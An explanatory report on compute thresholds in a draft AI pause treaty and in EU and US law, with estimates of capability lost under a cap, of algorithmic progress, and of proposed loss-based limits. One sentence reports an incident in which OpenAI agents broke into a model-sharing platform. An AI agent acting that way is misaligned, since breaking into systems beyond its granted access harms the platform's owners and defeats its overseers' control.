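Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose to limit compute because inspectors can measure it. Nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, so they set the main limit below the level at which they expected danger with 2025 algorithms, which also left a buffer for better algorithms. They called their numbers best guesses. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations and training gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24, so both exceed the limit.

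That buffer is small. The team assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threefold buffer would last one year and a fivefold buffer about a year and a half. The draft dates from November 2025, so by the end of 2026 a developer using the latest methods could probably get close to DeepSeek-V3's level within the limit.

The lower limits have more practical reasons. Models trained with 10^22 operations had so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed that amount by accident. The limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Many had public weights, which no government could recall, but a treaty could stop people from improving them substantially.

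The most contentious part of the draft is its restriction on research. Parties would ban work on better general-purpose training methods, and any run above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would check the code. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The team thought this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

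Without such a ban, the limits on hardware would have to keep tightening. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100s to a single chip in two and a half years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which the team considered wrong even if it proved possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years' progress at once.

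### Thresholds in current law

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, such as evaluation and reporting. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The EU's count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

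California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also had a compute threshold, and there is now no federal equivalent.

None of these laws directly reduces what a model can do. At most, a developer might stop just short of a threshold to avoid the paperwork. The treaty's main limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American ones, and crossing it would be illegal.

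### The loss forgone

If a developer always splits the compute budget between size and text in the best way, the Chinchilla formula reduces to one with a single variable:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor of 1.7. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the 2024 refit.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Extra loss from stopping at 10^24 | Extra loss, 2024 refit |
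|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.20 | – | – |
| 10^25 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10^27 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

A hundredfold cut in compute, from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, therefore raises the prediction loss by about 0.10 nats per token. This is less than the gap of at least 0.14 nats between an eight-billion-parameter model and a trillion-parameter one, partly because a developer under a compute limit can still choose a suitable model size.

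The figures are rough because rounding the exponent makes the reducible losses 8 to 10% lower than they would be with the published constants, and because every row lies beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. The formula also describes 2022 methods. Better algorithms lower the loss at every level of compute, so the differences between rows are more useful than the losses themselves.

### The scores attainable under the limit

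Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated what developers can achieve on tests with a given amount of compute. They collected results for about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and tested roughly 2,000 more themselves. Many were different versions of the same base model, adapted by different people. For each of six tests, they fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below at any given level of compute:

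score = s₀ + h / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C))).

The score starts near s₀, rises as compute increases and levels off at s₀ + h. C counts only the compute used in pretraining, when the base model learns to predict text. Using the top 2% as the boundary, instead of the single best model, keeps a few outliers from determining the curve.

They then checked whether a curve fitted to older models still held for newer ones. It held on four tests, where the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, newer models scored above the curve.

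| Test | Attainable score at 10^24 | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some early movement |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH, level 5 | 53.9% | Rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable |

Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. This suggests that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge, while later training brings out the reasoning. If so, a compute limit would restrict knowledge more than mathematical ability.

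The finding of "stable" is weaker than it sounds because it covers a short period. The oldest group of models ended in June 2024 and the newest in March 2025. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, nine months of progress is worth little more than a doubling of compute, which could easily go unnoticed on a curve that spans several orders of magnitude.

Reasoning models have since scored much higher. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, so OpenAI could have trained it under the treaty. At high reasoning effort, it scored 74.8% on MMLU-Pro and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA questions. These results aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's, which gave models little room to reason before answering. But they show that what a model can do under the limit depends on how people use it as well as how they train it.

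The two gpt-oss models lie on either side of the limit. Linear interpolation between their scores, on a logarithmic scale of compute, gives an estimate for a model trained with exactly 10^24 operations of about 74% on GPQA Diamond and 47% on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations. The larger model, trained with five times that compute, scored 80% and 58%, so the loss is again bigger in a field that depends on knowledge, in this case medicine.

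Judging by a more recent model, Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B, a developer complying with the limit in late 2026 might be about nine to twelve months behind the frontier. That is how far the model's Progress Index score of 300 puts it behind the best model. As its name indicates, it uses about three billion parameters on each token, so Alibaba could train it on about 55 trillion tokens with 10^24 operations, more than three times as many tokens as Kimi K2 was trained on. The model complies with the limit if all its training, including reinforcement learning, used fewer than 10^24 operations. But it may have been trained with help from larger models, and under a worldwide treaty there would be no new larger models to help train its successors.

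### How much compute frontier models use

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that these totals include reinforcement learning.

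"Most" allows for the largest models having used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, took 3 × 10^26 operations as a working figure for Claude Fable 5 and guessed that a bigger model, whose training Anthropic had put off until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10^27. These outsiders' estimates differ by a factor of three or more for models of the same generation.

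The disclosure weakens the case for the American threshold. A law that applies only above 10^26 operations misses many of the strongest models. McCandlish said that because the rules relied on this number, they did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing models. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought a developer might stay at the frontier in future without a single run above 10^26. Compute would still matter, but more of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

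Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That threshold would presumably cover most frontier models, though McCandlish did not say how little compute was used by the models that fell well below 10^26.

The disclosure puts most of the year's Claude models within a factor of a hundred of the treaty's limit, so complying would sacrifice less capability than many people assumed. Cheating would also take less hardware than they assumed. About 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform 10^24 operations in three days and 10^26 in ten months. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, and another commenter expected that a pause could not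 last as long, because secret projects would be easier.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. Anyone with 16 chips would need two centuries to do that. The danger comes from large data centers, which the treaty would allow to keep running existing models. Inspectors would have to detect a violation there within days.

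### How long better algorithms would take

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a shortfall of a factor S disappears after

t = ln S / ln g

years. For a hundredfold shortfall and g = 2.8, this gives 4.6 / 1.03, or about four and a half years. The table also shows a faster pace and one that a research ban might achieve. The last column assumes that the ban cuts progress to a tenth of the 2.8-fold pace, which means a gain of 11% a year.

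| Frontier run to match | Shortfall | Years at 2.8-fold | Years at 4-fold | Years under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 22 |
| 10^26 | 100 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 45 |
| 10^27 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 67 |

These are the times needed to match models of a fixed strength, such as those of 2026. They don't apply to a developer trying to catch up with rivals who keep improving.

A gain of 2.8-fold a year means that the compute required halves every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this estimate with two others, of six months and seven and a half months, and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. It says that the eight-month and six-month estimates, which concern training, are misleading for different reasons. It says the third, which concerns the cost of running models, mostly reflects distillation from ever better large models, which would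 stop appearing under a treaty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found somewhat faster progress than earlier work, but its results were broadly consistent with that work.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate of up to 60-fold a year, which would close a hundredfold gap in just over a year. A critic replied there that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match those two with much less compute, without any great advance in the best methods. The lower estimates are more relevant for a treaty that starts from today's efficient frontier models.

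Progress may have sped up in 2026, however. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's base models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. More compute could explain some of that, but McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability, and expected AI systems to speed up the search for further improvements. Four and a half years could then be too long an estimate. On the other hand, Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help less in small training runs. Developers under the limit might therefore not get their full benefit.

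The research ban would do more than the compute limit to make the loss of capability last. Without the ban, new models would match those of 2026 by about 2031, and four and a half years later people could match them with 10^22 operations, which need no permission. With a ban as effective as the table assumes, new models would not match those of 2026 until about 2070. The table's 11% is only an illustration, since nobody has tried to stop research of this kind. Some of the research needs little hardware and would be hard to detect, although a developer who wanted to use the results in a run above 10^22 operations would have to show inspectors the code.

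### Objections to counting operations

In 2025 writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described three problems with compute thresholds, one of which is that some operations add far more capability than others. Reasoning training appears to have raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1, a version of the same model, probably with less than 10% more compute. They estimated that spending the same operations on more pretraining would have had almost no effect.

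The treaty's limit on further training partly addresses this. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining its base model, by Epoch AI's estimate. Pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23, six times what the treaty would permit for an existing model. For new models, the treaty's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning. But methods are improving, and 10^23 operations might later achieve what took DeepSeek six times as many. The limit's effect also depends on whether inspectors add up successive runs on the same model, since a developer could otherwise do several that each stay below it.

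The second problem is compute that regulators don't count. A developer can use a large model to teach a small one, to write its training text or to grade its answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic text took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The treaty defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters. Running an old model to produce training text or grades adjusts no parameters, so on a plain reading those operations wouldn't count, and a model trained with 10^26 operations before the treaty could teach new ones trained with 10^24. The draft treats data generation as a training method, so inspectors could prevent this by leaving it off the approved list.

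Third, tools and other software add capability after training. A model that can run code and search the web can do more than the same model without those tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code made a general model much better at programming without further training. The draft largely doesn't restrict such additions, because its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques, such as prompting, that don't change the model's parameters.

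Longer reasoning raises a similar concern, but it seems to substitute for only about a tenfold increase in training compute before the gains level off. Ruiloba Portilla therefore concluded that compute thresholds remain useful, but worried more about a loop that the philosopher Toby Ord had described. In this loop, a model reasons at length to produce good solutions, a successor of similar size trains on them until it can reach the same answers quickly, and the process repeats. The cost of reaching a given score on the Intelligence Index was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes the first step cheaper. Outsiders can't tell from public data whether companies already run such loops. Each round would need a new training run, which the treaty's inspectors could see if it took more than 10^22 operations.

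Epoch AI and its co-writers still recommended using compute to choose which models to examine more closely. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training, outsiders can check the amount afterwards, and the writers expected the most capable models to go on using the most. Compute works less well as the basis for a ban, because no second test corrects the mistake if a model below the limit is dangerous or one above it would have been harmless.

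### What a pause would forgo

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty gives up useful AI, ends America's lead and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They consider these losses acceptable if there is even a 10% chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction. They don't estimate the benefits that would be lost. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) reported finding no great analysis of the question.

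Guthmann proposed a scenario to make the question precise. Everyone can use models at the level of Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, and teams can spend a hundredth of the original training compute on updating them each year. People can also keep improving the software around the models and reorganizing companies to use them. Guthmann then asks how much lower economic growth would be after one year, or five, than if training had continued. The treaty is stricter than this scenario, because 10^23 operations are a thousandth of 10^26, not a hundredth.

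The loss of capability is easier to estimate than the loss of welfare. Frontier models have been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, nearly twice the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Mozilla's report gives a doubling time of 5.5 months for the length of task that models can complete, which is 4.5-fold growth a year. A one-year pause would end with models behind where they would otherwise have been by roughly these amounts, and by more if progress is speeding up.

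The total loss grows faster than the length of the pause. Suppose each year of progress would have added one unit to the yearly benefits of AI. After a pause of T years, yearly benefits are T units lower than they would have been, and the accumulated loss is about T²/2. That is 12.5 units for a five-year pause and 50 for a ten-year pause. This matters for the treaty because its drafters doubted that five years would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

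The benefits of AI would keep growing for some years without any new training, because many companies have barely begun to use existing models. Work on narrow scientific models could also continue almost unaffected. Emulating stellar spectra as accurately as astronomers need takes about 5.6 × 10^18 operations, less than a thousandth of the level at which reporting begins. The main loss would be the benefits that only stronger general models could provide, such as new mathematics or faster drug discovery, and those are the hardest to estimate in advance.

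## A constant budget against a growing frontier

If only one developer accepts a ceiling, its training budget is held at a fixed level while the budgets of uncapped developers grow every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the resulting gap in capability should still eventually close, because extra compute improves models less and less.

### Two losses falling to the same floor

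They compared two developers who start with the same training budget. One spends the same amount every year ($1,000 in their example), and the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. That rate is the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022, divided by 1.4 because hardware performs 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year. Better algorithms also make each operation 2.8 times as effective each year. Both developers benefit from these gains, so the first's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the second's 14-fold.

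For loss they used the compute-only form of the Chinchilla formula, L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155). Subtracting one developer's loss from the other's removes the floor of 1.7 and leaves

gap = R × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)),

where R is the reducible loss both start with and t is the number of years. The gap is zero at the start. It grows while the bigger spender's loss falls faster, then shrinks once that developer has little reducible loss left to remove. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

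t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

By then the constant spender has 49% of its original reducible loss left and the other has 26%, so the gap is about a quarter of R. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.057, the gap peaks after about nine years (ten in the paper). The peak is the same height because changing the exponent only stretches the time scale.

A cap on operations is stricter than a cap on spending because cheaper chips don't allow more operations. Under an operations cap, the developer's effective compute grows only 2.8-fold a year. By the same calculation, the gap peaks at 3.8 years, when it is a third of R.

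Both calculations assume that the capped developer starts level with the frontier. If it instead adopts a limit of 10^24 operations when its rivals already use 10^26, its loss starts 0.10 nats above theirs. This is close to the largest gap, just under 0.11 nats, which occurs after eleven months. The gap then falls to 0.08 nats after five years and 0.04 after ten.

Measured in time, however, the capped developer falls steadily further behind. Its effective compute grows 2.8-fold while the frontier's grows 14-fold, so after t years it reaches the level that the frontier reached after (ln 2.8 / ln 14) × t, or 0.39t, years. If they start level, it is about three years behind after five years and six after ten. Small models that fit on a graphics card have stayed a fairly steady six to twelve months behind, but their developers had no limit on training compute and could use ever better teacher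 models.

To show what a shrinking loss gap means, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. For a 5% chance of error, the expected number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the loss gap in nats. A gap of 0.1 nats takes about 27 tokens to detect, and a gap of 0.01 nats takes about 265. Fewer tokens would be needed if the text came from a specialized subject on which the models differ more.

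They expected people with a constant budget for running models to catch up with the frontier sooner than people with a constant budget for training them. They assumed that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold each year, so the same budget runs a model that is effectively nine times larger. Under compute-optimal training, such a model takes about 81 times the training compute. Eventually the user can afford to run the frontier model. This depends on someone else training the large model, which a cap on everyone would prevent.

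### The paper's own data

Gundlach and colleagues checked their argument against the scores of commercial models. The scores of the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to those of the best models at any price. This supports their argument about running costs, but we can infer little from it about a developer with a training ceiling, because companies can sell access to large models cheaply.

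For training, they had to use parameter count as a proxy for compute, and they called the result inconclusive. Among models of equal size, the gap to the frontier seemed to be constant or growing. A growing gap was compatible with the theory, which predicted a peak around 2027 if seven-billion-parameter models were at the frontier in 2023, as they assumed. But the largest gap they observed on MMLU-Pro came in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the theory predicted.

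The starting date is also doubtful, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Starting in 2020 puts the predicted peak in 2023, close to the observed one. If moving the starting date by three years lets the theory fit either result, the theory hasn't been tested much. Fixing the parameter count doesn't fix the budget either, since developers have trained models of a given size on more and more text.

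### Measures with and without an upper limit

In July 2026 the same three researchers and two colleagues qualified the argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that whether the gap closes depends on how it is measured. They called a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero whenever both increase their compute exponentially, however much faster one's compute grows. They called it "mighty" if the gap persists.

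The first result concerns measures with an upper limit, such as the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly. If more compute never lowers the score, both developers approach the same maximum, so the gap between them must shrink to zero. Negative loss also has an upper limit, because no model can get below the irreducible loss.

For measures without an upper limit, the boundary is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, log log C. Take effective compute of 14^t and 2.8^t. The logarithms are 2.64t and 1.03t, and the difference between them keeps growing. But one is always 2.56 times the other, so taking logarithms again gives a constant difference of ln 2.56, or 0.94. On a measure that rises in proportion to log log C, the frontier therefore keeps a constant lead. If the measure rises more slowly than that, the gap closes. If it rises in proportion to log C or faster, the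 gap grows without limit. (The theorem also requires the measure's growth to be reasonably regular.)

Log log C grows extremely slowly, rising by only 0.69 when C goes from 10^24 to 10^48 operations. A capped developer can therefore catch up on a measure without an upper limit only if that measure improves almost imperceptibly. The classification is the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but convergence takes longer.

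Many measures that have a limit are closely related to measures that don't. When a model's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% and then to 99.99%, the gains are 0.9 and 0.09 percentage points, but errors become ten times rarer each time. Someone who needs a fixed number of correct answers cares about the percentage points, while someone who runs billions of transactions may care about each tenfold reduction in errors. Similarly, the rate at which a model misbehaves can't exceed 100%, but if more capable models can do more damage each time, the expected harm can rise without limit even as misbehavior becomes rarer.

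Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. The other wants to give the agent the longest task it can complete with an acceptable risk of failure. The first will eventually see little reason to pay for a frontier model, while the second will always benefit from a better one.

Some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. As long as algorithms keep improving, a fixed cap on size, data or compute delays these dangers but does not remove them.

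### Small errors over long tasks

The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit, although its error rate at each step does have a floor of zero. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, and that a single error ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. The longest task that the model completes with probability q then has

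n = ln q / ln(1 − ε)

steps. For q = 50% and an error rate of 1%, this gives 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles the length to 138.

If both models then reduce their errors tenfold, to 0.1% and 0.05%, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.05. But the task lengths rise to 693 and 1,386 steps, so the difference between them grows from 69 steps to 693. On tasks of 100 steps, the gap in success rates shrinks from 24 percentage points (37% against 61%) to less than five (90% against 95%). A capped model can thus catch up on any one kind of task while falling further behind in the length of the longest task it can do.

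Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, which weakens the assumption that one mistake is fatal. The link between loss and errors is also rough. Fogelson and colleagues argued that the error rate should fall in proportion to reducible loss, so halving the error rate would take about 90 times the compute. If compute grows 14-fold a year, the frontier's task length would then double every 1.7 years. METR measured it doubling about every seven months over several years. Lower text loss therefore can't explain most of the increase, and a forecast based on loss alone would greatly underestimate how fast the gap in task length widens.

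To illustrate the two kinds of measure, Fogelson and colleagues started from METR's trend. They assumed that a developer with constant spending matched the frontier when GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and then advanced along the same trend at 55% of the speed. They described the results as stylized estimates, not forecasts. The table gives some values calculated from their published code.

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier task length | Constant-budget task length | Gap in success on 4-hour tasks |
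|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 13 points |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 47 points |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 8 points |

After ten years, the developer with a constant budget has nearly caught up with the frontier on four-hour tasks, but frontier models can handle tasks more than 200 times as long. If the cap were on operations instead, the developer could handle tasks of about 15 hours after ten years and would still trail the frontier by 24 points on four-hour tasks.

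### When only rank counts

In some contests, a tiny advantage brings the whole reward. If a government gives a contract to the developer whose model scores highest on a test, a developer with a frontier model that scores 99.9% wins it over one with a capped model that scores 99.8%. Even as the scores converge, the capped developer earns nothing from such contracts. Fogelson and colleagues noted that their theorems don't cover rewards of this kind, because they depend on the competitor's performance as well as one's own.

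Games show how much the choice of opponent matters. In a common way of rating players, each has a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability

γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

A player who keeps improving eventually wins almost every game against an opponent of fixed strength. Chess programs on cheap phones can now beat world champions, so running a program on a supercomputer instead gives no further advantage against humans.

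The result is very different if the two programs play each other. Studies of several board games have found that strength rises as a power of training compute. Suppose for simplicity that it rises in direct proportion, and that the frontier developer's compute grows fivefold a year while the other's stays fixed. The frontier program would win 83% of games after one year, 96% after two and more than 99% after three. Algorithms that help both equally would not change this. But extra strength may stop mattering in a game where both programs approach perfect play.

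Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that average loss might be a poor guide to such contests, because an opponent can look for the situations a weaker model handles badly. This can happen in trading, litigation and computer security. A capped model that defends a network well against today's attackers could later lose to attackers with better models, even if it had improved in the meantime.

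### Algorithms that need scale

The constant-budget model assumes that a new algorithm multiplies every developer's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that much of the past gain went to developers with large budgets. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small training runs and added estimates from other papers, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

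The biggest innovation was the replacement of the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. The team trained models of both designs with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. To get within 3.4 nats of the irreducible loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To get within 2.5 nats, it needed 29 times as much. In their fits, reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows as

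C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28.

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it.

Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave a 352-fold gain from the transformer. Balancing model size and text better, as in Chinchilla, added a factor of 3.7. The other changes counted added a factor of 2.6, and together the factors multiply to about 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on size, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

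A developer who already uses transformers and Chinchilla scaling can gain more from them only by adding compute. Frontier models seem to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, simply because they get bigger, but the same models may show no gain when compared with an ordinary transformer. A measured rate of algorithmic progress is therefore a poor predictor of what a developer with a fixed budget will gain.

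The extrapolation is fragile. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter can move the total anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 operations. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objected that the study extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude and leaves out improvements in data. He guessed that training becomes about ten times more efficient each year, with a range of 2 to 50, once improvements in data and later training are included. He also pointed out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent algorithms.

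In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought mostly accepted the finding but thought it might be an underestimate. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain, but other studies have found gains of 7- and 20-fold that grow with compute. Using figures from the first version of the paper, Forethought calculated that efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations, compared with every 7 months for developers whose budgets grew. It concluded that a strict limit on training runs would hold back progress for longer than the treaty's drafters assumed, which would weaken their case for a ban on research.

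Direct experiments at small scale also suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's best-known open training recipe with each year's open text collections, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, training became 12 times more efficient with better text and 3.7 times more efficient with better recipes. Measured together, the two improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, less than the 2.8-fold in the constant-budget model. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning or text written by models, so the true figure is probably higher.

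Patel and Han's result for data is partly good news for a capped developer. Careful selection of training text matters a great deal for a small model, which has little capacity, while a large model can absorb almost anything useful. They therefore suspected that the gains from selection would shrink as models grow. If so, some improvements favor small training runs, as the transformer favored large ones.

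Progress looks faster when measured against a fixed target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so progress at small scale can't have been very slow on every measure. But training time also falls when programmers make better use of the same chips, which doesn't help under a limit on operations.

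Past progress may have favored large runs only because budgets were growing and researchers looked for whatever worked at the next size up. Under a lasting cap, they might look for and find algorithms suited to small runs instead. History provides some support for this. In a discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a critic of an earlier study noted that the study's three largest advances had all begun at very small scale. An idea can take little compute to discover even if it mainly improves large models.

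*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* couldn't test whether progress depends on scale because it had too few suitable models across different levels of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still thought in November that progress might be much slower if training runs couldn't grow, though he counted METR's claim of "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence against this.

### Methods that rivals keep secret

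A capped developer also can't benefit from improvements that its competitors don't share. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of the progress is secret. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They estimated how a model's score depends on its compute, release date and developer.

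The method converts each effect into an equivalent amount of compute. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. Progress shared by all developers raised them by 0.69 over the period, equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within one company, the most efficient models were about 40 times as efficient as the least.

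At the frontier, secret methods mattered much less. Compute explained 77% of the top model's score at the start of the period and 88% at the end. Among smaller models, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and secret and shared methods contributed about equally. A capped developer works with these smaller models, where methods matter most. An unusually skilled one could make up much of a hundredfold shortfall in compute against an unskilled rival, but not against an equally skilled one.

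Mertens and colleagues count good data, engineering skill and the use of teacher models as part of a developer's "secret" advantage. Microsoft's 60-fold advantage could partly reflect larger models that wrote its training text, because the compute count for the smaller model trained on that text excludes the compute those larger models used. Much of the compute data for closed models comes from outside estimates, although the main results held without them.

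The table shows how much these doubts matter under a ceiling on operations, using the 0.155 exponent. The frontier's training compute grows fivefold a year in every row. In the first row, both developers get Epoch AI's faster rate of algorithmic progress. In the others, the frontier gets the full 2.8-fold and the capped developer gets the amount shown. The secrecy row assumes that the capped developer misses half of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) and makes no discoveries of its own.

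| Algorithmic progress for the capped developer | Yearly factor | Peak of the loss gap | Height of the peak | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate, for both developers | 10 | 2.1 years | 19% of R | 3% of R |
| Original assumption, fully shared | 2.8 | 3.8 years | 33% | 19% |
| Doubling every 13 months | 1.9 | 4.6 years | 48% | 35% |
| Half of progress secret | 1.7 | 5.0 years | 54% | 43% |
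| Rate measured at 10^19 operations | 1.57 | 5.2 years | 58% | 48% |

As long as the yearly factor stays above 1, the loss gap eventually closes. Fogelson and colleagues made the same point about secret and scale-dependent progress. The gap can close slowly, though, taking about 14 years to fall to a tenth of R at the original rate and 33 years at the slowest rate in the table. If the capped developer made no algorithmic progress, the gap would grow until it equaled all the reducible loss the developer started with.

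## A limit on loss itself

As training methods improve, developers can build better models within a fixed limit on size, data or compute. A limit on loss would not loosen in this way, because better methods would only let developers reach it sooner and with less hardware. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026.

### The proposal and the curve

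Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea with the White House Accords, in which AI companies had agreed to set safety standards.

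Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that later methods mostly make use of that intelligence. He described a model that predicts text as a compressor. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits a program needs to store it using the model. A million tokens take about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91 nats per token, and about 137 kilobytes at 0.76.

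To measure loss fairly, a developer needs text that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI uses its own private program code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by that model's team, records their joke that a model is its loss on the company's code. The term log-perplexity on OpenAI's chart is another name for loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss near 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when models reach 0.68 to 0.70.

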